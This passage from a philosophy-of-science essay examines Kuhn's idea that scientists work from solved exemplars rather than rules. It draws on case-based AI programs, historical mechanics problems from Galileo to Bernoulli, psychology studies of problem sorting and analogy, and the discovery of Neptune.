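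They did not discard the old rules, however, and CASEY also relied on general knowledge. The group that built HYPO went on to build CABARET, which combines legal precedents with rules. Some programs use almost no general knowledge. Aamodt and Plaza call them instance-based and say they need a relatively large number of examples to compensate. These programs only classify, so they never have to adapt a solution. Case-based programs therefore reduced the number of rules people had to write, but most of those that did more than classify still needed some. Neural networks trained on examples later outperformed both approaches on many tasks, and they typically contain neither hand-written rules nor a library of cases.

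### From programs to people

Even if the three premises were entirely true, anyone drawing a conclusion about physicists would still have to explain why a program's failure is evidence about a person. A rule-based program may fail because its designers chose the wrong rules or too few, or because the computer was too slow to apply them, and none of these causes is evidence of how a physicist thinks.

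A weak program can still be a good model of how people think. Newell and Simon wanted the General Problem Solver to simulate human thought, and compared its steps with transcripts of students who thought aloud while solving logic problems. If the students struggled in the same places as the program, its limitations would be evidence that it modelled their thinking well.

The elicitation bottleneck is different because it is a finding about people. Experts interviewed to help build the programs found it hard to state their rules, but this would also be true if they used rules without being aware of them.

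Many critics have challenged Kuhn's claim that a research community can operate on exemplars rather than rules. A success is easier to interpret than a failure here, because a single example that worked without rules would refute anyone who says this is impossible. CASEY doesn't qualify because it used rules. Clavier came closer, but people adapted its layouts, so it doesn't show what happens when nobody in the system uses rules.

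A second difficulty is that many case-based programs were never meant as psychology. Leake distinguishes two motives for the research, modelling human behaviour and developing useful technology. A program that cuts the cost of choosing valves need not resemble an engineer's mind, so evidence about people has to come from studies of people. Aamodt and Plaza cite John Anderson's finding that people use past cases as models when learning to solve problems, particularly early on, and work by W. B. Rouse which indicates that experts rely on past cases too. Aamodt and Plaza were promoting the field and give these studies only a sentence or so each, but the studies support the case-based reading of Kuhn more directly than any program could. Aamodt and Plaza also conclude from psychology that people combine several types of knowledge and several methods of reasoning. This fits Kuhn's claim that rules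 do not account for everything scientists share, but not the idea that scientists use no rules.

### Hidden rules

Nickles himself anticipates the most serious objection, that a case-based program has only moved its rules into the procedures that abstract, index and retrieve its cases. The program has to abstract, sorting its cases into types and dropping part of their context, because a memory that kept every new case in full detail would soon be overloaded.

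Critics can draw on Watson (1999), *Case-based reasoning is a methodology not a technology*, though Watson's own concern is how to classify the approach. He describes four case-based applications that variously use nearest-neighbour matching, induction, fuzzy logic and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An SQL query returns every record that meets certain conditions, so it is a plain rule. If such a program counts as case-based, we can infer from the label that it reuses old cases, but very little about how it finds them.

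The medical example from the account of similarity scores makes the objection precise. Changing the weights on symptoms, age and history from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 made the program copy old patient A's treatment instead of B's. Symptoms matter as much as age and history combined under the original weights, and more than twice as much under the new ones. Each set of weights amounts to a general statement that applies to every patient the program will see, so it is hard to see why it should not count as a rule.

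The contribution of the cases can be made just as precise. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on symptoms, age and history, subtracting B's score from A's shows that the program prefers A when

0.5w₁ > 0.7w₂ + 0.5w₃

The designer sets the weights, and the numbers multiplying them come from comparing the patients. A matches the new patient better than B does by 0.5 in symptoms, while B matches her better by 0.7 in age and 0.5 in history. The original weights fail this test, but the new ones pass.

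With the original weights, a third earlier patient, C, who matches the new patient by 0.6 in symptoms, 0.9 in age and 0.8 in history, would score 0.73. That is higher than B's 0.65, so the program would copy C's treatment even though the weights had not changed. Kindi observes that the verbs in a grammar drill are dispensable because they are only instances of existing rules. The program cannot dispense with its earlier patients in this way, because the weights set how much symptoms matter but contain no treatments to prescribe.

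According to Nickles, defenders of case-based reasoning admit some hidden rules but insist that the cases remain primary. The example supports a more modest claim, because the solution comes from a case but a rule helps to decide which case. Neither can replace the other, so "primary" seems too strong, but the cases have a practical advantage. As Aamodt and Plaza say, keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalising from it. A doctor could add patient C without reconsidering how much age ought to matter.

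It is less clear that this would satisfy Kuhn. In the Postscript he says that explaining how people recognise similar situations will not answer the question "Similar with respect to what?". He treats that question as a request for a rule, and advises resisting the temptation to look for a full set of criteria. The medical program gives an explicit answer, with numbers to one decimal place. Kuhn also rejects any reconstruction in which rules are abstracted from exemplars and then used in place of them. The program meets this second requirement because it goes back to the patients' cases every time. An ordinary case-based program therefore meets only one of his two requirements. A program that learns what to count as similar from its own results, as one version of Zhou and colleagues' agent does, comes closer to meeting both, because its designers do not have to specify in advance what makes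 two tasks alike.

Nickles also replies that the early Kuhn allowed that deterministic laws might govern the neurons, but denied that expert scientists consciously use such rules. Kuhn thought that a neural mechanism could potentially explain the recognition of similarity in full, and when he wrote the Postscript he was experimenting with a computer program to study it at an elementary level. Nickles adds that the rules would probably be useless as advice even if somebody discovered them, because they would be extremely complicated and nobody could state them in the concepts that scientists work with. He doubts that a detailed knowledge of mechanics would have helped the baseball player Willie Mays run down a fly ball.

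This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to give students a rulebook. It doesn't answer a critic who wants to know how physicists solve problems, because it grants that hidden rules may be operating. It doesn't favour cases either, since laws about neurons are as different from a library of cases as from a list of rules. Scientists also follow many rules that they can state and teach, such as checking that both sides of an equation have the same units.

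According to Nickles, more radical Kuhnians may say that even applying a logical rule depends on matching patterns first. The idea is easiest to see with a physical law. Before someone can use the rule that the energy of an isolated system stays constant, she has to recognise that the system in front of her is close enough to isolated. She might have a rule for that too, but she would then have to recognise when that rule applied, and so on. At some point she must simply see that a rule applies. This seems right, and if so, no set of rules could fully explain how she applies the law. It doesn't follow that she sees this by recalling a solved case, and Nickles says that these issues are far from decided.

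The defensible part of the argument concerns what a scientific community has to share. Its members can train newcomers and agree on solutions without agreeing on a written set of rules, and worked examples teach much that experts have trouble putting into words. The elicitation bottleneck supports this claim quite well. Case-based programs give very little support to the stronger claim that scientists solve problems without any rules, because these programs need some way of deciding what counts as similar and often need rules for adapting old solutions too.

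### Historical cases as exemplars of method

Nickles raises a dilemma for philosophers who draw rules of method from historical episodes. Episodes that only illustrate what the philosopher already believed are not evidence, and if the episodes are meant as evidence, a handful chosen at will cannot support a general rule.

Nickles proposes that philosophers use well-chosen episodes as exemplars instead, but with conditions. The proposal would need controls on how people select and treat the cases and a check on the tendency to apply them too widely, and many of the cases should be specific to a discipline. Otherwise a follower of Popper could offer Newton and Einstein as models, add Marx, Freud and Adler as warnings, and claim that this collection provides all the methodology we can have.

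Nickles also sees that exemplars work only for people with the right training. Physicists have that training in physics, but he doubts that anyone has expertise broad enough to cover science in general. Policy makers often have to judge science as though they had such expertise, and he advises them to take concrete historical examples more seriously than general rules.

In *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, Pitt (2001) argues that even very good case studies cannot support philosophical claims. A philosopher who picks a case because it fits her thesis invites the suspicion that she has arranged the history to suit it. If she starts from the case instead, she cannot reasonably generalise from it, or even from two or three cases.

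Pitt adds that philosophers have no criteria for deciding what counts as a case. He lists sixteen contexts in which a historian might place Galileo, including the Archimedean tradition, the Counter-Reformation and the struggle to support his family. Concepts also change. Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through a telescope. The space probe named after him measured one of them, Io, and transmitted the encoded measurements to Earth, where computers turned them into a picture. If both count as observations, the concept of observation has changed a good deal, and Pitt doubts that we can learn from Galileo's case what a scientific observation is today.

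Pitt's partial remedy is to trace a "problematic", the set of concerns that motivates a group of investigators such as Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo, from its origin to its end. The historian can then start from a group of people, without deciding in advance what counted as science. But Pitt is not sure that even such long studies would be philosophically useful.

Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz, in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, identify the worry about hand-picked cases as one of selection bias. Nickles's proposal is open to this worry too. He avoids Pitt's other worry, about generalising from cases, because a person who uses a case as an exemplar only tries it on the next problem to see whether it helps. But she still has to choose the case. A physicist who models a problem on the wrong example can often find out from an experiment, while a philosopher who models her account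 of one discovery on her account of another has no equally clear test.

Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* (2001) is a reply to Pitt in the same issue of *Perspectives on Science*. Burian agrees with Pitt that there is no such thing as the scientific method, so the case studies he defends do not test universal theses about it. They begin with some general knowledge of a particular issue and illustrate styles of scientific work that standard philosophical analyses handle badly. One of these is exploratory experimentation, in which scientists vary the conditions to see what happens without testing a definite hypothesis. Burian also describes cooperation between disciplines, which can give scientists several independent ways to reach an entity they know only through theory and help them correct the biases each discipline has on its own.

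The reply works for modest claims like this. One well-documented episode is enough to show that scientists sometimes make progress by exploratory experiments, even if a philosopher went looking for it. Nickles needs more from his cases, because an exemplar has to guide what people do next. An official deciding whether to fund exploratory experiments would want to know how often they lead to progress, and she could not learn that from episodes philosophers picked because they were instructive.

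## Seeing a new problem as like a solved one

Historical episodes can also show in detail how scientists model one solution on another. Kuhn's example in the Postscript is three problems in mechanics that Galileo, Christiaan Huygens and Daniel Bernoulli solved over about a century. Kuhn describes them in one paragraph without equations. Adding numbers makes it easier to see what each man kept from the previous solution and what he had to change.

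### From an incline to a water jet

Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness. According to Kuhn, Galileo learned to see this as like a point pendulum, a pendulum with all its weight in a tiny bob, which also swings up to the height it started from. The string makes the bob follow an arc while the ball follows straight slopes, but the shape of the path doesn't affect the height regained.

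The likeness between a pendulum bob and a rolling ball extends to the heights they reach but not to their speeds, and nobody could find this limit just by looking. If we ignore losses, a bob that has fallen through a height *h* moves at *v* = √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. After a fall of 1 m, that is 4.43 m/s. A solid ball that rolls down through the same height reaches only about 3.74 m/s, because some of the energy it gains goes into spinning. It still gets back to its starting height because the spin helps to carry it up the other side.

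Huygens worked on pendulums whose weight is spread along their length. On their own, the parts near the pivot would swing faster than the parts further out, but the rod forces them to move together. He wanted to find the length of the point pendulum that would keep time with the whole pendulum. One example is a light rod with two equal masses, one 0.5 m from the pivot and the other 1 m.

Huygens imagined such a body as a set of point pendulums, with bonds between them that he could release at any moment. Suppose the rod starts from rest and swings down until the outer mass has fallen 10 cm. The inner mass has then fallen 5 cm, and the centre of gravity, halfway between them, has fallen 7.5 cm. Now release the bonds. Each mass goes on alone and rises as far as its own speed will take it. The outer mass is moving twice as fast, and the height a body can reach depends on the square of its speed,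 so the outer mass will rise four times as far as the inner one. Huygens's condition is that the centre of gravity rises exactly as far as it fell. If the inner mass rises *x* cm, then

(*x* + 4*x*) / 2 = 7.5, so *x* = 3

The inner mass rises 3 cm and the outer one 12 cm.

Now let a point pendulum of length *L* metres swing in step with the rod. At the moment of release its bob has fallen 10*L* cm. It is moving at *L* times the speed of the outer mass, so it could rise 12*L*² cm. A point pendulum rises as far as it fell, which gives

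12*L*² = 10*L*, so *L* = 10/12 ≈ 0.83 m

For equal masses at distances *r*₁ and *r*₂, the general formula is *L* = (*r*₁² + *r*₂²) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂). *L* is the same wherever in the swing we release the bonds, so the two pendulums swing in step throughout.

Galileo's result is false for either mass taken alone. The outer mass falls 10 cm and rises 12, while the inner one falls 5 cm and rises 3, because the rod has transferred motion from the inner mass to the outer. Huygens kept the idea that what falls can regain its height, but he applied it to the centre of gravity. If he had copied the old case and treated the rod as a point pendulum with its bob at the centre of gravity, he would have got a length of 0.75 m and a period of 1.74 seconds for small swings, when the true period is 1.83. Huygens built clocks, and in a clock that error would amount to more than an hour a day.

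In his *Hydrodynamica* (1738), Bernoulli considered how fast water flows out of a hole in a tank, a system with no rod and nothing that swings. Suppose the hole is small and lies 1 m below the surface of a wide tank. In a very short time, a small mass *m* of water leaves through the hole and the surface sinks slightly. The rest of the tank looks the same as before, so the net effect is as if *m* had moved from the surface to the hole, a fall of *h* = 1 m. If *M* is the mass of all the water, the centre of gravity of the water in the tank and jet together has fallen by *mh*/*M*.

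Next, as Huygens did with his masses, let every particle of water rise separately as far as its speed will carry it. The water in a wide tank is almost still, so only the water in the jet rises appreciably. It reaches a height of *v*²/2*g*, which lifts the common centre of gravity by *mv*²/(2*gM*). Setting the rise equal to the fall gives

*mh*/*M* = *mv*²/(2*gM*), so *v* = √(2*gh*) ≈ 4.43 m/s

This is the speed of Galileo's bob after a fall of 1 m. Bernoulli followed Huygens in comparing the fall of a connected whole with the rise of its separated parts. But Huygens had a fixed set of masses, and the rod determined their relative speeds. Bernoulli had to choose an interval so short that the surface hardly dropped, and he could ignore the motion in the tank only because the tank was wide.

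Kuhn says that from this view of the problem "the long-sought speed of efflux followed at once." His description is a little generous, because Evangelista Torricelli had already published the result in 1644, after comparing the jet with a falling body. Still, the problem fits Kuhn's idea of a good puzzle, which has a known answer but an uncertain route to it.

The sequence also helps answer a question that Kuhn's general remarks leave open, whether a scientist alters an old answer or replays the method behind it. Huygens and Bernoulli replayed a method. The rod example shows that altering the answer would have been hard, since you cannot get from Galileo's pendulum to 0.83 m by adjusting a length until you know how the masses share their motion. Kuhn describes what case-based reasoning calls adaptation, but he leaves out retrieval, because he does not explain how Bernoulli came to think of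 a pendulum when he was interested in a tank.

All three solutions use one law, the principle of *vis viva* ("living force"), which people usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn argues against treating the three problems as mere applications of this law, because its words are almost useless to someone who does not already know the problems. His argument is convincing for the tank, where no drop of water travels from the surface to the hole during the interval. A reader who looked for the "actual descent" would not find one until somebody had shown him how to count it. But Bernoulli needed the law as well, since a tank and a pendulum have little in common apart from obeying it.

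Kuhn makes a similar point about Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, which he calls a "law-sketch" because its form changes from one problem to the next. For a body in free fall it becomes

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

where *s* is the distance fallen, and for a simple pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ it becomes

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*²

Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, becomes a pair of equations for two oscillators that pull on each other, and for a gyroscope the resemblance to *f* = *ma* is even harder to see. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. Kuhn, who had been such a student, says the trouble is almost always in setting up the equations. It usually goes away when students find a way to see the problem as like one they have already met.

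### Ducks, geese and swans

This practice gives the student the acquired similarity relation, a trained ability to see which problems are alike without necessarily being able to say in what respect. Scientific examples of learning it were too complex for Kuhn's purpose, so in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, a paper he gave at a 1969 symposium, he describes a small boy called Johnny walking through a zoo with his father.

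Johnny can already recognise birds. His father points to one and says it is a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right but calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more rounds, he can tell the three apart as well as his father can. Kuhn leaves out remarks the father might have made, such as that swans are white, to isolate what pointing and correction can do.

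Kuhn thought the walk had changed how Johnny's brain processes what his eyes receive. At first the differences between one swan and another stood out as much as those between swans and geese. By the end, features such as the length and curve of the neck stood out and others had faded. Kuhn meant his experimental computer program to model this change. The program receives a string of numbers for each bird, transforms each number, and treats the results as a position in a space where nearby points are similar.

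A small example shows how training could rearrange this space. Suppose that each bird gets a score from 0 to 10 for neck length and another for whiteness. A white swan has the scores (9, 9), a grey young swan (8, 3) and a white goose (4, 9). The distance between two birds is

*d* = √((difference in neck)² + (difference in whiteness)²)

The two swans are 6.1 apart, while the white swan and the white goose are only 5.0 apart, so the program would group the white birds together. If the corrections double the scale for necks and halve the scale for whiteness, the swans are 3.6 apart and the white swan and the goose are 10 apart.

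Kuhn says that the machine can compute these adjustments itself if somebody tells it which birds belong together and which do not, and if the birds can form clusters. Similarity therefore depends partly on what the community teaches and partly on how the world is, since no amount of correction would separate ducks from geese if the pond also held every possible intermediate bird.

Johnny's sister could learn the same three groups by attending mainly to bills. As Nickles notes, Kuhn allowed members of a community to identify things in different ways, and thought that up to a point the variation makes no difference to what they do. They need the same groups, which is less than the same definition. A difference between them might come out only when they met an unfamiliar bird, and Kuhn suggests that a visit to Australia might provide one. (Australian swans are black.)

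Kuhn gives a similar example from physics, using Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*, which relates electric current to voltage and resistance. Suppose two philosophers are trying to reconstruct what a group of physicists means by resistance. One defines it as voltage divided by current, and the other as the reading of a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for measuring resistance. Both definitions fit everything the group has done so far. Then an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. The first definition makes Ohm's law true by definition, so under it she has discovered that resistance varies with voltage. Under the second, she has discovered that the law breaks down. The two descriptions would lead to different research, so a philosopher who writes either definition into the group's practice attributes to the group a commitment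 it did not have. This is a good argument against claiming to have found *the* rule behind a practice, although the physicists cannot tell from the old examples which description to choose either.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic difficulty. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so a judgment of similarity seems to need a prior decision about which respects matter. Abrantes (1998), in *Kuhn e a noção de 'exemplar'*, thinks that Kuhn knew of this objection and stayed very vague about what makes two problems similar. At the symposium, Kuhn told the philosopher Frederick Suppe that he had in mind a definite procedure, one that works with similarity rather than criteria. The bird program is such a procedure, and it partly answers Goodman, because the corrections determine which respects matter and Johnny never has to decide. But they do this only for birds, and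 nobody had a program that could do the same for tanks and pendulums.

There is also some evidence that a rule can replace the training, even for recognizing birds. Professional chick sexers, who tell male from female day-old chicks, take a long time to learn the skill and find it hard to describe. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave beginners brief instructions about where to look and what shape to look for. The beginners then did about as well as the professionals on a set of photographs. The professionals may well have learned from examples, as Kuhn would expect, but a usable rule existed. Kuhn doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with as little help from words as Johnny had.

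### Whether scientists literally see the likeness

Kuhn's critics complained that he made scientific thought too much like looking. Nickles agrees that it "seems naive" to treat a boy's learning about waterfowl as the same sort of thing as a graduate student's learning to tell "up" from "down" electron spin. He cites the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who argued in 1982 that observation in experimental science is not perception in the ordinary sense. His main example was the detection of neutrinos, particles that reach us directly from the Sun's core. Physicists spoke of observing the centre of the Sun when they counted the argon atoms that formed in a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a mine.

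Kuhn had conceded part of this in the Postscript. He wrote that we do not see electrons or electric currents, only tracks and needles, and he called his talk of seeing them a metaphor that would eventually have to go. But he defended it for the time being with two examples. In a cloud chamber, a passing particle leaves a trail of droplets in vapour. A layman sees droplets and has to work out what they mean, whereas Kuhn claims that a trained physicist literally sees the track of an electron. With an ammeter, which measures current, the physicist probably has the same sensation as the layman. Yet he only needs to check which scale to read, while the layman would have to trace the wires and experiment with batteries and magnets. Kuhn concludes that interpretation begins where perception ends, and that where perception ends depends on training.

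This is a reasonable reply for instruments that an expert can read at a glance, but it doesn't help much with the neutrinos. Several steps of explicit theory connect a count of argon atoms with the centre of the Sun. When the count came out lower than predicted, physicists argued for decades about which step was wrong. They could hardly have had that argument if they had simply perceived the result.

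The objection also applies to Kuhn's best example. Nobody could see a resemblance between a tank and a pendulum by looking at them. Huygens had to imagine releasing bonds that he could not release, and Bernoulli had to imagine water flying upwards particle by particle. According to Savelsbergh (2002), physics differs from bird-watching because the features that matter in a physics problem are mostly "second-order" ones, which a person has to infer from the description using background knowledge. Anyone can see a swan's neck, but the fall of a centre of gravity usually has to be inferred. So "seeing" a problem as like another often means working out a description under which they are alike. Nickles mentions that perception is making something of a comeback in research on mental models, some of which people seem to run using the visual system. Even then, a person must first decide what to picture.

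Bird suggests that an art expert who can tell who painted an unfamiliar picture is a better comparison than waterfowl. Her judgment may feel instinctive, but it comes from long study of the painter's other work, and it improves when she takes time to examine the brushwork and pigments. Bird quotes the art dealer Bendor Grosvenor on the historian Max Friedländer, who attributed paintings at a glance. Only about half of his attributions have survived. A strong impression of likeness can evidently be wrong, so an expert needs some way to check it, as Huygens could by timing a pendulum.

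### A community like a guild

Just as Johnny needed a father who already knew the birds, scientists need teachers who already know which problems count as alike. Nickles compares the community Kuhn describes to a medieval guild. Its members have expert knowledge and keep a sharp boundary between themselves and everyone else, including experts in other sciences. Professors, journal editors and peer reviewers control who gets in. Novices receive standard training on the same problems, and at the advanced stages they work under someone, somewhat like an apprentice under a master.

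Scientists learn mostly by example, so an expert differs from a well-read amateur largely in knowing how to do things. Like a guild, the scientific community also expects loyalty to its tradition. A young scientist who is too critical of its assumptions risks her career, and Nickles adds that such criticism threatens the community too.

Physicists can share a sense of which problems are alike because they learn to compare new problems with the same solved ones. If each had trained on a private set of problems, each might have developed a different sense of similarity, and no two could have relied on agreeing about a new case. Comparison with solved problems also explains why Kuhn could treat training and research as essentially the same activity. An exercise that is routine for an expert is a hard puzzle for a student, who does a small, heavily constrained piece of research in solving it.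 Nickles thinks this is too neat, partly because he doubts that trained experts keep the original examples in mind at all.

Barnes (2002) argues in *The Problem of Social Order in Science* that if scientific competence comes only from taking part in the work, outsiders cannot adequately evaluate it. If scientific knowledge were a matter of laws and equations, an interested layman could quickly learn a few and check the experts' advice. Barnes observes that people who want outside control of science therefore tend to read Kuhn as defending the experts' privileges. They have a point, because a community that trains all its members to see the same likenesses may also train them to miss the same differences, and it has excluded the people best placed to notice those differences.

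Real guilds fit the comparison less well in one respect, since many had detailed written statutes about materials and workmanship. But nobody learned to make a shoe by reading a statute, and Nickles has in mind the kind of knowledge needed to make one.

### How physicists sort problems

Kuhn's account implies that training changes which problems look alike. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested almost exactly this in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, though they were studying expertise rather than Kuhn. They gave 24 mechanics problems from a textbook to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics. Without solving the problems, the participants sorted them into groups by how similar their solutions would be, then explained the groups.

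The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, and the doctoral students by the physical principle that would solve them. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, lists typical novice groups such as "incline", "pendulum" and "projectile motion", and expert groups such as "energy conservation" and "Newton 2". *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates the difference with three problems adapted from the study. A novice groups the two that look alike. An expert pairs one of them with the third, which looks quite different, because both depend on the conservation of energy.

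A novice who sorted Kuhn's three historical problems in this way would put the incline, the pendulum and the water problem in separate piles, while a trained physicist could put all three in one.

Bird counts the result in Kuhn's favour, and it is good evidence that people at different stages of training group the same problems differently. But it cannot show that practice on examples made the difference, because the doctoral students had heard many more lectures than the undergraduates as well as solving more problems, and they were a more select group to begin with. The support for Kuhn is also weaker because the doctoral students could say in what respect the problems were alike. Kuhn thought we should resist that question, yet "energy conservation" is a good answer to it. He could reply that the students saw the likeness first and found the label afterwards. They explained their groupings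 only after sorting the problems, so the result does not show which came first. However, the doctoral students sorted no faster than the undergraduates, so there is no sign that they recognised the likeness at a glance.

Later studies found a less clean division between experts and novices. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* (2011), Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students, and compared them with physics graduate students and academic staff. They found a large overlap between the graduate students and the introductory students in the calculus-based course. Some beginners sorted by principle, and some graduate students sorted poorly. In 2012, Wolf and two colleagues reported that attempts to repeat the 1981 result often fail because whether the task separates experts from novices depends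 heavily on the choice of problems. They found that a few carefully chosen problems were enough to separate the two groups.

The overlap does little harm to Kuhn's account, because he wrote that the number of problems a student must do before seeing as the group sees may vary widely. The dependence on the choice of problems is a bigger problem. Because of it, the studies cannot show how often grouping problems by surface features and grouping them by principle give different results in ordinary scientific work. A trained sense of similarity would matter in the cases where the two differ.

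### Having a case and failing to use it

In sorting tasks, people see all the problems at once, but a scientist with a new problem has to recall a similar one that has already been solved. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied how often people do this. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a patient has a stomach tumour, and rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

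Before they saw the medical problem, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he divides his army and sends small groups along many roads to arrive together. As *Visual Analogical Problem Solving* (1987) describes the procedure, participants went straight from the story to the medical problem with no hint that the two were connected. The experimenters then asked them for a solution that the story suggested.

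Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the results of the 1980 experiments and of a further set that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983:

| Condition | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | about 10% |
| Story, no hint | about 30% |
| Story, then a hint to use it | about 50 percentage points more |

So the story alone raised the solution rate by about 20 percentage points, and the hint raised it by another 50. The hint also came with a second attempt at the problem, which may account for a little of the second increase. But most of the people who could adapt the general's plan to the tumour did not think of doing so without the hint, even though they had read the story only minutes earlier.

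Gick and Holyoak's participants adapted the story fairly well once somebody pointed it out, but most failed to retrieve it on their own, even though they already knew it. Designers of case-based programs found nearly the reverse, since their programs could usually retrieve some case but had great difficulty adapting it.

Many participants in the first experiments made comments suggesting that they had found it useful to imagine the scene, so Gick and Holyoak then tried diagrams in place of stories. According to Pedone and colleagues, noticing the connection remained a major obstacle with diagrams. This is awkward for anyone who takes Kuhn's talk of seeing literally, because the participants had seen a picture of the solution but did not see the new problem as like it.

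Kuhn's students, however, do a long series of related problems, while most of these participants had read one story. In their 1983 paper, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak found that people who had compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to use it without a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) review studies in which beginners in statistics, computer programming and word processing often used worked examples as guides to new problems. Unprompted transfer was much rarer when the two problems came from different fields and looked different. These experiments suggest that normal science is about the best setting for transfer, because it keeps to one field and trains people on many examples.

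It is less clear that textbook exercises prepare students for retrieval, that is, for recalling a relevant solved problem. The experiments suggest that this is the step where people most often fail without a hint. As Kindi points out, students get their exercises already presented as similar to a worked example, so they have the hint from the start.

### Analogies in working laboratories

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists reason in their own work, rather than on set puzzles. He spent months in leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, where researchers present unfinished work and the others question it. A typical one-hour meeting included between three and fifteen analogies. The scientists used them to propose hypotheses, design experiments and work out why an experiment had failed. Nearly all the analogies came from biology,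 often from work on the same organism or a related one. Comparisons as remote as an army and a tumour were rare, and the scientists used them mostly to explain something to other people.

This is the closest evidence there is to what Kuhn described, and it supports his view that scientists model a new problem on one from their own tradition. They do so without an experimenter's prompting. Bird also cites Dunbar's studies among the work showing that analogy is central to scientific thinking, and adds that scientists use different kinds and depths of analogy for different purposes. Not all of these analogies draw on exemplars in Kuhn's sense, since an analogy with last month's failed experiment may be very useful even though no community holds up that experiment as a model.

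Dunbar was puzzled that students in laboratory experiments, by contrast, so often missed a useful analogy. He and Isabelle Blanchette asked ordinary people to make up analogies for Canada's budget deficit, and most of the analogies came from outside politics and finance. People can evidently get past surface features when they choose the source themselves. But an analogy that only has to make a point is easier to find than one that has to solve a problem, because many sources can make the point, while perhaps only one will lead to a solution.

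The meetings probably account for some of the difference. Gick and Holyoak's participants had one story each and worked alone. A biologist who presents a puzzling result has a dozen colleagues who have each run different experiments. She does not have to remember the right case as long as one of them does, and a colleague who says that the same thing happened with another strain gives her the hint.

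## How scientists choose problems and recognise answers

A colleague's hint helps the biologist only if she can tell that it answers her question. To do so, she must recognise an answer she did not already know. In his dialogue *Meno*, Plato asked how this is possible, and Nickles built his 2002 chapter around the problem.

### Plato's paradox

In the dialogue, Socrates and a young aristocrat called Meno try to say what virtue is. After several failures, Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. Socrates restates the complaint as a dilemma that seems to make inquiry impossible. You cannot inquire into something you already know, because you have it, and if you don't know what you are looking for, you will not recognise it even if you stumble on it.

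Plato answers that the soul knew everything before birth, and that what we call learning is remembering. To show this, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on it has the right area.

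We can explain the boy's success without supposing that he remembered the answer from an earlier life. He didn't know which line to draw, but he knew that the new square needed an area of eight square feet, so he could tell that sides of four feet and three feet were wrong. The dilemma assumes that you know either everything about what you seek or nothing. But the difficulty returns when nobody has a test as clear as the boy's, as is common in research. Nickles asks which few of the hundreds of papers in recent volumes of *The Physical Review* will matter for the future of physics, and no comparable test can settle that.

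He also mentions a biological version of Plato's paradox. The immune system has to recognise a seemingly unlimited variety of foreign substances without attacking the body's own cells. The immunologist Niels Jerne realised, while walking through Copenhagen, that he could model this problem on the paradox. According to his 1955 theory, the body already carries a few antibodies of very many kinds before it meets an invader, and the invader only selects the ones that fit.

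According to most answers to the paradox, the inquirer already has the knowledge in one way but not yet in the way she wants. Nickles reads Kuhn as giving an answer of this type, though Kuhn never put his view that way, and finds a sketch of it in the second to fifth sections of *Structure*. He also reads Kuhn's attacks on Popper and other philosophers as showing that research would be impossible if scientists worked as those philosophers described. Plato wanted inquiry to end in a definition or proof that states what the inquirer had known all along, whereas Kuhn's scientists start from solved cases they know how to use and end with more of them, and much of what they know is never put into words.

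### From Uranus to Neptune

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated. They already had model solutions for planets that disturb each other, such as Laplace's work on Jupiter and Saturn in the 1780s. In those problems, the astronomer knows both planets and calculates the effect of one on the other. Urbain Le Verrier worked backwards, from the effect on Uranus to an unknown planet that could cause it. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within a degree of it.

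In Nickles's account, scientists trained on exemplars notice a few problems and pass over most others. Uranus strayed only slightly from its calculated path, but this stood out to people who knew how closely a planet should follow such a path. Kepler had tried hard to explain why there were exactly six planets. Newtonian astronomers had no similar solved problem to work from and largely left the question alone. Nickles stresses that scientists do not examine every possible problem in turn and reject most of them. He thinks that would be inefficient, and it reminds him of Popper's method of proposing hypotheses and trying to refute them.

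Le Verrier also knew from the solved cases what a good answer would look like. He needed to find the mass and orbit of a planet whose pull, added to the pulls of the known planets, would remove the errors. The same cases gave him the equations for calculating that pull. Galle knew to look near the predicted place for a point of light that was missing from his star chart.

Recognising the answer still took some judgment. Le Verrier had predicted a planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is about 30 times as far. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, argued that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had predicted and that Galle had found it by a happy accident. Most astronomers still accepted Neptune as the answer, because its pull does account for the errors in Uranus's predicted motion. The exemplars settled what sort of thing would count as an answer,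 but astronomers could still argue about how closely the planet had to match the prediction.

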